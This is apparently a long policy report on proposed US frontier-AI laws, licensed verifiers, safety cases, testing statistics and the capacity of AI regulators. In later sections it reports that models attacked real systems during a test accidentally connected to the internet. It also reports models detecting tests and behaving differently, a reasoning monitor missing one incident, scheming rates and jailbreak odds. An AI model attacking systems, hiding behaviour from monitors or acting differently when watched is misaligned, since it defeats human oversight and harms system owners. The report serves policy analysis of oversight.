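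Under the FRONTIER Act, only the largest developers would need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the IVO would judge whether a developer's safety practices were adequate, whereas an ordinary auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its framework. This addresses a weakness in the state laws, because an IVO could object that a developer's promises were too weak even if the developer had kept them.

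The July version was also supposed to replace differing state rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Bullock (2026, *Congress Should Do Something*) had called the earlier discussion draft the best federal proposal yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

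None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revision therefore answers Bullock's main complaint, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Trahan says the two are still talking. With the change, a federal verifier and an Illinois auditor could both examine the same model, and its developer could also have to meet further state requirements.

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the request on state laws but not the one on standards. SAFE comes closest to what the groups asked for, although it uses government evaluators, whose independence from the company differs in kind from that of private auditors.

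Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would give the government a much heavier burden of proof. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

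These limits would protect developers from orders based on vague suspicions. But a model that made it easier to develop a pathogen over the next two years might not pose an "imminent" risk, and the delay could give someone time to steal or misuse it. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

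### Who licenses and pays the verifiers

The idea of licensed private regulators for AI goes back at least to 2019, when Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private bodies to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these bodies, which could design its own tests. The government would check their work and could revoke their licences.

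Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the first FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework of this kind. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, quoted by Capitol Releases, said AI moves too fast for fixed rules and wanted competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competing verifiers could produce better tests, because they could replace outdated ones without waiting for Congress.

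Real-world outcomes are a poor way to judge verifiers if the main danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a careful verifier leaves a 0.5 percent chance of disaster each year and a careless one leaves a 2 percent chance. The chance of a clean record after five years is about 97.5 percent for the careful verifier (0.995^5) and about 90 percent for the careless one (0.98^5). The government would therefore need to examine verifiers' work as well as their records.

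Verifiers could end up approving models without real scrutiny if developers chose and paid them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator the following year. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so a verifier that earned the same amount from each would lose about a fifth of its income if one left.

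Government-run assessment would avoid this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, suggests that it could be set up faster than a new private industry and be more independent, given how few laboratories there are. The case for private verifiers is stronger if many more companies need checking or the government cannot hire enough specialists.

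Financial auditing is a precedent for a regulated market of private checkers. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect auditors of public companies and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Those companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but licensing and inspection have not eliminated inadequate audits.

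Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls FRONTIER a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. For example, a verifier who arrives in December can learn much more about a March decision from records the developer made in March than from an explanation it wrote for the audit.

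### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, often at prices too low to cover the cost of honest measurements. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

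The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others were each assigned an auditor at random, and a central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then visited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

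Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is roughly enough to make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than 58 percent of plants under the old system. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear punishment from the regulator.

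The experiment is strong evidence that private checkers can approve companies without real scrutiny when those companies choose and pay them, and that better incentives can make checkers more honest. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A law that adopted only one of them might achieve much less.

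Central payment would be the easiest change to copy for AI. Developers could pay a levy to the Commerce Department, which would pay the verifiers. Random assignment would be harder, because a verifier might need to have expertise in biology, a security clearance and no financial ties to the developer. If only two verifiers qualified, a developer could still try to please both.

CAISI could also repeat some of the verifiers' tests. Suppose a verifier runs 30 tests on a model and misreports the results of three. If CAISI repeats six tests chosen at random, it has about a 50 percent chance of including at least one of the three. Repeating 12 raises the chance to 80 percent. CAISI would need access to the same version of the model, and the verifier must not know in advance which tests CAISI will repeat.

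Repeating a verifier's tests would catch false reporting more easily than a poor choice of test. The engineers in Gujarat could measure smoke from the same chimney against a legal limit. An AI verifier could accurately report results from tasks that were too easy to reveal the danger, and CAISI would get the same reassuring results if it repeated them.

Honest reports also make little difference unless a regulator is willing to act on them. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that polluted heavily. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization (IVO) could find serious weaknesses in a model, but without a binding federal standard, the government would have to justify each decision to block a model separately.

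The same economists later tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution at a similar group of Gujarat plants. They reported in 2018 that doubling the inspection rate improved compliance only slightly. The extra inspections were random and found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own targeted visits. An AI regulator would therefore do well to combine random checks of the verifiers with investigations of the developers it has most reason to suspect.

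### The case against approval before release

Requiring approval can delay models that would do more good than harm. A model that finds security flaws could help hospitals and banks fix their software, and a competitor might meanwhile release a similar model in a country without an approval system. Delays can also grow if there are too few reviewers. If five laboratories each submitted six models a year and each review took six weeks, three review teams could complete only 26 of the 30 reviews each year, leaving eight models waiting after two years.

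Reviewers could reduce the delay by starting while the developer was still training the model. Evaluators based inside the company, as SAFE proposes, would find this easier than outsiders who arrived just before release. Officials could also let hospitals and banks use the model during the review. A strict deadline would help developers, but it would weaken the review if they could release the model whenever officials missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a review before release is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

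Large companies can also afford approval more easily than small ones. A $5 million review would take 0.025 percent of the annual revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but a tenth of a start-up's $50 million budget. Established developers could gain further if officials based the tests on procedures those companies already used.

The first FRONTIER Act would have reduced this problem by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest developers. A small company could still have released a very capable model with less scrutiny. Public funding for start-ups' reviews would preserve the safety check but shift some of its cost to taxpayers.

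Political abuse is a more serious objection after the Fable 5 case. All three proposals place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire, so the president could influence the regulator's decisions. Independent verifiers provide some protection, because an official who rejected a favourable report would have to explain why. But the government also licenses the verifiers and could threaten to withhold their licences.

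Written standards, published reasons and quick appeals would make abuse easier to detect. The concern about political control is therefore partly a reason to write a better law, although a future administration could still misuse the powers Congress created.

An approval system could also give officials influence over what people read. The Cato Institute identified free expression as an issue to examine in the discussion draft that led to FRONTIER. The concern is realistic, since China's filing system tests chatbots mainly for their answers on politics and discrimination. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting reviews to named hazards, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and forbidding officials to judge the political views a model expresses.

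### Constitutional questions

Congress has wide power over AI sold across the country. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, would regulate AI development and deployment in "interstate and foreign commerce", which the Constitution puts under federal control.

Under the First Amendment, American courts are particularly suspicious of laws that require permission before someone can speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system. It said the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected, decide within a short, fixed time and get a prompt ruling from a court. If judges applied the same rules to AI models, they would reverse the burden of proof and the default in the MONITOR Act.

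The government would argue that its licensing decision depended on what a product could do, not on any opinion in the product's output. Courts have accepted similar arguments. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that computer code can be speech, but upheld restrictions on a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to require permits for large events in parks, without the full safeguards required in the film case, because the rules did not depend on what people said.

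Under these precedents, a test of whether a model can break into a computer would probably be easier to defend than a test of whether its answers are misleading or offensive. But the Supreme Court has not settled whether releasing an AI model is speech, so a developer could ask a court to block a licensing law before anyone applied for a licence. Congress could write the law so that incident reporting and testing would survive if judges struck down the approval requirement.

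Disclosure rules could also face a legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated controversial content. Requiring a company to publish the results of a hacking test looks safer than requiring it to publish its views on which risks society should accept, because test results are facts.

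The Constitution limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies such as verifiers. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company helped calculate the charges, partly because a federal agency kept the final decision. An IVO that advised the Commerce Department would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that could veto a release on its own.

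Companies could object to inspections by SAFE's evaluators under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In a 2015 case about hotel records, the Supreme Court said businesses must usually be able to challenge an inspection demand before facing a penalty. The Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms, but not for AI. The inspections would be most likely to survive a challenge if the law specified what evaluators could examine and gave companies a quick way to contest requests that went further.

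Emergency orders could be lawful even if the developer had no prior hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop mining that posed an imminent danger. The law set out when they could act, and a mine owner who asked for temporary relief was entitled to an answer within five days. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that recent AI proposals do not make clear what evidence would justify a shutdown. A developer could challenge an emergency order on that ground, and a judge might have to decide, without an agreed test, whether a model was dangerous enough to stop.

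## What could count as evidence that a frontier model is safe

The MONITOR Act would require developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. This rule would work as a ban on new models if no available evidence could satisfy the regulator, and would be a formality if any well-written document could. The best-developed proposal for a standard between these extremes is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

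### Claim, argument and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Companies now also write them for offshore oil platforms, military aircraft and high-rise buildings. The regulator typically sets a goal, and the company explains how its design meets it. This approach suits technologies too new or too varied for detailed rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

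*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case. The objective is the claim that the system is safe enough, and the scope is the conditions under which that claim holds. The evidence supports the claim, and the argument explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. A developer can't just show that it followed a standard or used the best available tests, because the claim has to be about the outcome.

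A developer might claim that its chatbot, offered only through the company's own servers, would not significantly help an untrained person make a biological weapon. As evidence, it might report that 50 volunteers with the chatbot planned a laboratory procedure no better than 50 others with a search engine. The developer would have to explain why the exercise resembles the real task, why volunteers would try as hard as a terrorist, and why 100 people are enough to reveal a difference. If it later published the model's weights, it would need a new argument, because the original covered only use through its own servers.

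It is easy to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier AI example that presented test results as direct support for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the results supported it.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make. The table adds examples of the evidence for each and of what could defeat it:

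| Argument | Claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | It fails at dangerous tasks even when experts help it | Better tools or further training reveal the ability |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | Skilled testers cannot get past the safeguards | Someone finds a new way round them |
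| Trustworthiness | The model could cause great harm but behaves well | It behaves well in many varied tests | It behaves differently in real use |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The adviser has been right about similar systems | The adviser has the same faults as the model |

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks dangerous capabilities, but this argument becomes harder to make as models improve. In September 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026). It based this judgment on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The conclusion is useful, but a regulator would still have to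 decide whether "unlikely" is good enough.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can argue that safeguards will control it. Testers can check this by assuming that the model is hostile and trying to make it cause harm, so they don't need to know what it would choose to do. It is harder to show that the model itself is trustworthy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) supports the cautious practice of assuming that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and not treating its good behaviour as evidence of safety. Deferring to an AI adviser on whether the model is safe only postpones the difficulty, because someone must first show that the adviser is reliable.

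### A published example and its weaknesses

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case whose main claim is that a frontier model does not lead to a catastrophe. They divide this claim by hazard: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each, they describe controls during development, at release and afterwards.

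The weapons part starts with the training data, which contains relevant science that the developer cannot completely remove. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer also uses deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A designated "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

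OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Even a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 cases a day for a model that handled a million similar tasks daily. The safety case would have to explain why the remaining cases would not be disastrous.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the safety case before they train the model. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of the decisions they made throughout its design as well as its test results. A developer that starts writing the case just before release can only report that it looked for problems and did not find any.

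Safety cases can also encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Britain's Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards open.

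Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety" and respond that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout a system's life. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt also wants developers to collect such evidence, but instead of writing safety cases. The response from Feakins and colleagues is reasonable, but the Nimrod case came from an industry with far more experience of safety cases than AI developers have.

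A regulator could reduce the bias by paying a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected such "risk cases", but their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases, whereas a regulator could read both. It could also make developers state in advance which test results would lead them to abandon the claim that the model is safe.

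### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Let *p* be the unknown probability that a model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find an upper limit on *p* with 95 percent confidence, a statistician looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

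(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000. The true rate could be much lower or even zero, but if it were above one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

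Whether a failure rate of one in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the kind of failure and on how many people use the model. A chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day could fail up to 100,000 times and stay within the limit. That might be tolerable for rude answers, but not for usable instructions for making a nerve agent. China's filing standard accepts a much higher failure rate for rude answers.

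Testing for very rare failures soon becomes impractical. The same formula requires 3 million clean trials to establish a limit of one in a million. A manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show by testing alone that an aircraft meets the limit of one per billion hours. Aircraft engineers instead combine tests with analysis of each part and its backups. AI developers cannot yet analyze a model part by part to calculate how often it will fail.

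The result also depends on the developer reporting every attempt. If it tests 20 versions of a model that each fail on average once in 1,000 trials, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one version will complete 3,000 trials without a failure (1 − 0.95^20). A regulator that saw only the successful run would think the evidence was much stronger than it is.

### Attackers and changing uses

The 3/*n* formula applies to real use only if the test cases are a random sample of what the model will face. Attackers look for the cases that testers missed. If one wording in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards, 3,000 random requests will almost certainly not include it. But an attacker who finds that wording can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

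When Claude Fable 5 returned after the federal directive, Anthropic said a new automated filter, or classifier, blocked the reported jailbreak "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The actual danger was probably lower, because monitoring could stop a persistent attacker and Anthropic said the answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker.

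The 99 percent figure also applies only to a jailbreak that Anthropic already knew about. The new filter blocked more harmless coding requests, so a regulator that demanded a higher figure would have to consider the effect on ordinary users.

A better measure of safeguards against attackers is how much work it takes to break them and how much an attacker gains. Thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are reasonable evidence that one was hard to find, but not that none exists. Anthropic expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. After the model returned, the company invited outside researchers to submit new ones, which would help show how much effort they take and give the company a chance to fix them.

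A model's ordinary uses can also change, so a test that was accurate for the original mix of uses may no longer apply. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 simple questions but once in 50 long tasks that it carries out using other software. A test with 2,990 questions and ten long tasks has about a 79 percent chance of finding no failures. If long tasks later make up half of the model's use, its overall failure rate will be about 1 percent, ten times the 0.1 percent limit the test seemed to establish.

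A test with 3,000 trials may not provide 3,000 independent pieces of evidence. A developer could write 30 basic questions and make 100 small variations of each. If the model gets either all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10 percent.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A regulator could judge a model by an absolute standard, which limits its total risk, or a marginal standard, which limits the risk it adds to what is already available. Anthropic rejected a very strict absolute standard when it objected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It also argued on marginal grounds that its safeguards had made Fable 5's risks "comparable" to those of models already in use.

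Anthropic is probably right that demanding perfect resistance would stop nearly all releases, but an absolute standard can allow some risk. British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. In 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive added an upper limit. It normally considered a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year intolerable for members of the public, whatever the benefits. An AI regulator could set a similar limit, but nobody can yet estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to apply it.

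A marginal standard is easier to use because testers can give a new model and one already on sale the same hacking tasks, without calculating the probability of a disaster. If the new model does no better, refusing to approve it gives the public almost no extra protection.

The objection to a marginal standard is that the permitted risk can rise with each release. If each new model may add 5 percent to the existing risk, and each release becomes the baseline for the next, the risk could reach about 2.7 times the original after 20 models (1.05^20), even if every developer complies. Medical devices have the same problem when companies compare each new device with the last one.

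The baseline also depends on what competitors do. Three companies with equally dangerous models could each argue that releasing its own would add little risk because the other two would release theirs anyway. Each would be right if the others went ahead, but if all three waited, the danger would not reach the public. Published weights make this worse because nobody can withdraw them, so the baseline cannot easily fall.

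A regulator could prevent the ratchet by comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date and limiting the total increase in risk. After a few years, though, the regulator might refuse a model that was no more dangerous than others anyone could download. A marginal comparison therefore seems better for an urgent decision about one model, such as Fable 5, and a fixed limit seems better for deciding how much risk the whole industry may add.

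Poireault reported that Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Regulators could use such a scale instead of requiring models to resist every jailbreak. The companies writing the scale would be judged by it, so a regulator would need to check that serious jailbreaks would not be graded as minor.

### What present tests miss

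Some models have improved faster than the tests used to measure them. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted METR's tests, and few very long tasks were left to show its limit. A developer could not have used this result to prove that the model could not complete a 24-hour task.

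METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' abilities in AI research and development were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

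A success rate of 50 percent is also a poor threshold for safety. A model that completes a cyberattack once in 100 attempts could still be dangerous if an attacker can run it 100 times, and a safeguard has to work nearly every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the tasks a model can complete 99 percent of the time would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design.

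*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four similar ones, and each model was tested several times on each question. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four questions in a group correctly four times each for only 85.8 percent of groups.

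These results also show that failures were not independent. If each answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time (0.97^16). The models did so more often because their mistakes were concentrated in particular questions. A safety test that left out those questions could therefore miss a whole group of failures.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the models they tested probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions. The questions also did not cover dangerous abilities or safeguards. The study is more useful as evidence that high average scores can hide unreliable behaviour than as an estimate of how often a model will cause harm.

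In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models had attacked real systems after a partner accidentally connected a cybersecurity test to the internet. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that such serious misbehaviour was possible. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

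Anthropic then built a similar exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation. Models can sometimes detect tests and behave differently in them, so Anthropic could not tell how the newer models would behave on the real internet.

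Searching records of past behaviour can miss problems too. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records missed one of the four incidents. A later search of 481 million records found no others of similar severity. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the targets as simulated. Another system, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. This supports using several safeguards, provided they do not all rely on the model's own account of its behaviour.

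Even when useful evidence exists, outsiders may not be able to examine it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose when its findings depended on this evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. A regulator with the legal right to see the evidence and staff who understood it could form its own.

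## Regulatory capacity and countries that rely on others' reviews

Few governments have both the skill to test a frontier model and the power to stop its release. Britain's testing team is one of the strongest in the world but has no power over developers. Italy once forced a chatbot offline, but on grounds that required no testing. Most countries have no team that could test such a model, so they must decide how much to rely on reviews done elsewhere.

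### What the testing bodies have

| Body | People | Annual budget | Access before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Budget covers about 40 | About $15 million | Voluntary | None of its own |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million (about $88 million) | Voluntary | None |
| AI Office (European Union) | 140, including 40 on AI safety | Part of the European Commission's budget | The Commission can demand it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
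| Cyberspace Administration of China | No public figure for AI testers | No public figure for AI testing | Compulsory for most public chatbots | It can withhold filing or suspend a service |

By November 2026 the US government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although that summer's budget proposals use the old name. It has good access to models as long as developers cooperate. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often weaken or remove a model's safeguards for these tests so that testers can see what it can do as well as what it refuses to do.

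The EU's AI Office has stronger powers but fewer specialists than the British institute, and buys some outside expertise. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

### What a fully equipped CAISI would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in May 2026 what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in President Trump's AI Action Plan. Congress had given CAISI $10 million for the year. A $10 million government loan, spread over two years, brought the total to about $15 million. IFP assumed that each specialist would earn $195,200 and cost about $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

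IFP thought $26 million a year would be enough for basic tests and standards, and $84 million for the whole plan. The larger budget includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to run the tests and follow developments in AI, and $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries. Another $3.5 million would bring more experts into government. The remaining $32 million or so would cover computing, contractors, managers and support staff.

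These estimates are rough. IFP used one salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. Its method also implies only about $6 million a year for computing, which may be too little for tests in which a model works on its own for days. Above all, under the plan, CAISI would not approve releases. If Congress passed a licensing law, CAISI would need more money for reviews, written decisions and appeals.

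Politicians disagree more about how much extra money CAISI needs than about whether it needs any. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's smaller figure. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed close to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what it would require. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, both want at least $100 million.

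More money would not fix CAISI's other problems. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the government hired and fired a director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to the White House. This could bring CAISI more influence and funding, but critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry.

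Officials can also act without consulting the testers they have. Sexton points out that the report of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 went to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

### Pay and recruitment

Higher pay does not seem to explain Britain's larger team. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on seniority. The top salary is about $195,000, almost exactly what IFP assumed for CAISI. Some of the British institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

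Steady funding and interesting work probably help more. The AI Security Institute has a long-term budget commitment and priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. In its job advertisement, it also promises early access to several unreleased models.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit specialists for "tours of duty", a few years in government between jobs in industry. This would give CAISI people with recent experience of how companies build models, but it would also create a conflict of interest, because a tester who hopes to return to a company may hesitate to embarrass it. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his shares in Anthropic when he joined. The company was then worth about $4 billion and may now be worth $900 billion, so few recruits would find it easy to do the same.

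### Britain's testers and their lack of power

A government can learn a lot through voluntary cooperation, as the British institute has. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. IFP notes that the American agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access weeks later. The institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. They report such problems to the developers, who try to fix them.

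But the institute cannot order a developer to fix a problem or postpone a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules. For example, there is no legal right to examine models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release.

If the institute finds on a Monday that a model due out on Friday will plan an attack on a power grid, it can tell the developer and warn Britain's security agencies. It can also publish a warning, but the developer might then refuse to share its next model. The developer can still release the model if it thinks the institute is mistaken.

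The developer also decides how much the institute sees. The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models. But the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be accurate if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details and records.

The institute's weakness may be one reason companies are open with it. A developer that feared a ban would probably have lawyers check everything before it reached the testers. Similarly, many countries keep air accident investigators separate from the aviation regulator so that people will speak freely about mistakes. Parliament could copy this arrangement by giving the institute a legal right to test models and giving another body the power to block them. Developers would still know that the results might be used against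 them, but they could no longer respond by withdrawing access.

The government has begun to consider such powers. In October 2026 it said it would look at strengthening a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that ministers then proposed a clause granting very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Enforcing this abroad would be difficult because most leading developers are in the United States and China. Britain could keep a company's chatbot out of the British market, but that would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same model against a British hospital.

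### Italy's power to block

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. Access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and more control over their data and added an age check.

The authority objected to a data leak, the legal basis for using people's information and the lack of age checks. It could act without a laboratory because none of these objections required measuring what the model could do. The evidence behind them would have been no use for judging whether ChatGPT could help someone plan a cyberattack.

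Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities can order high-risk AI systems off the market. A small country's authorities may have to judge software for recruitment, lending, schools and policing, each of which requires different expertise. But the Act leaves general-purpose models to the European Commission, so the 27 member states do not each have to hire people who can test them.

### South Korea's optional confirmation

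South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, reduces the government's work by leaving the first judgement to companies. A company must consider in advance whether its system is "high-impact", meaning that it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in a listed field, such as health care, hiring, lending or energy. If the company is unsure, it may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether the system is high-impact.

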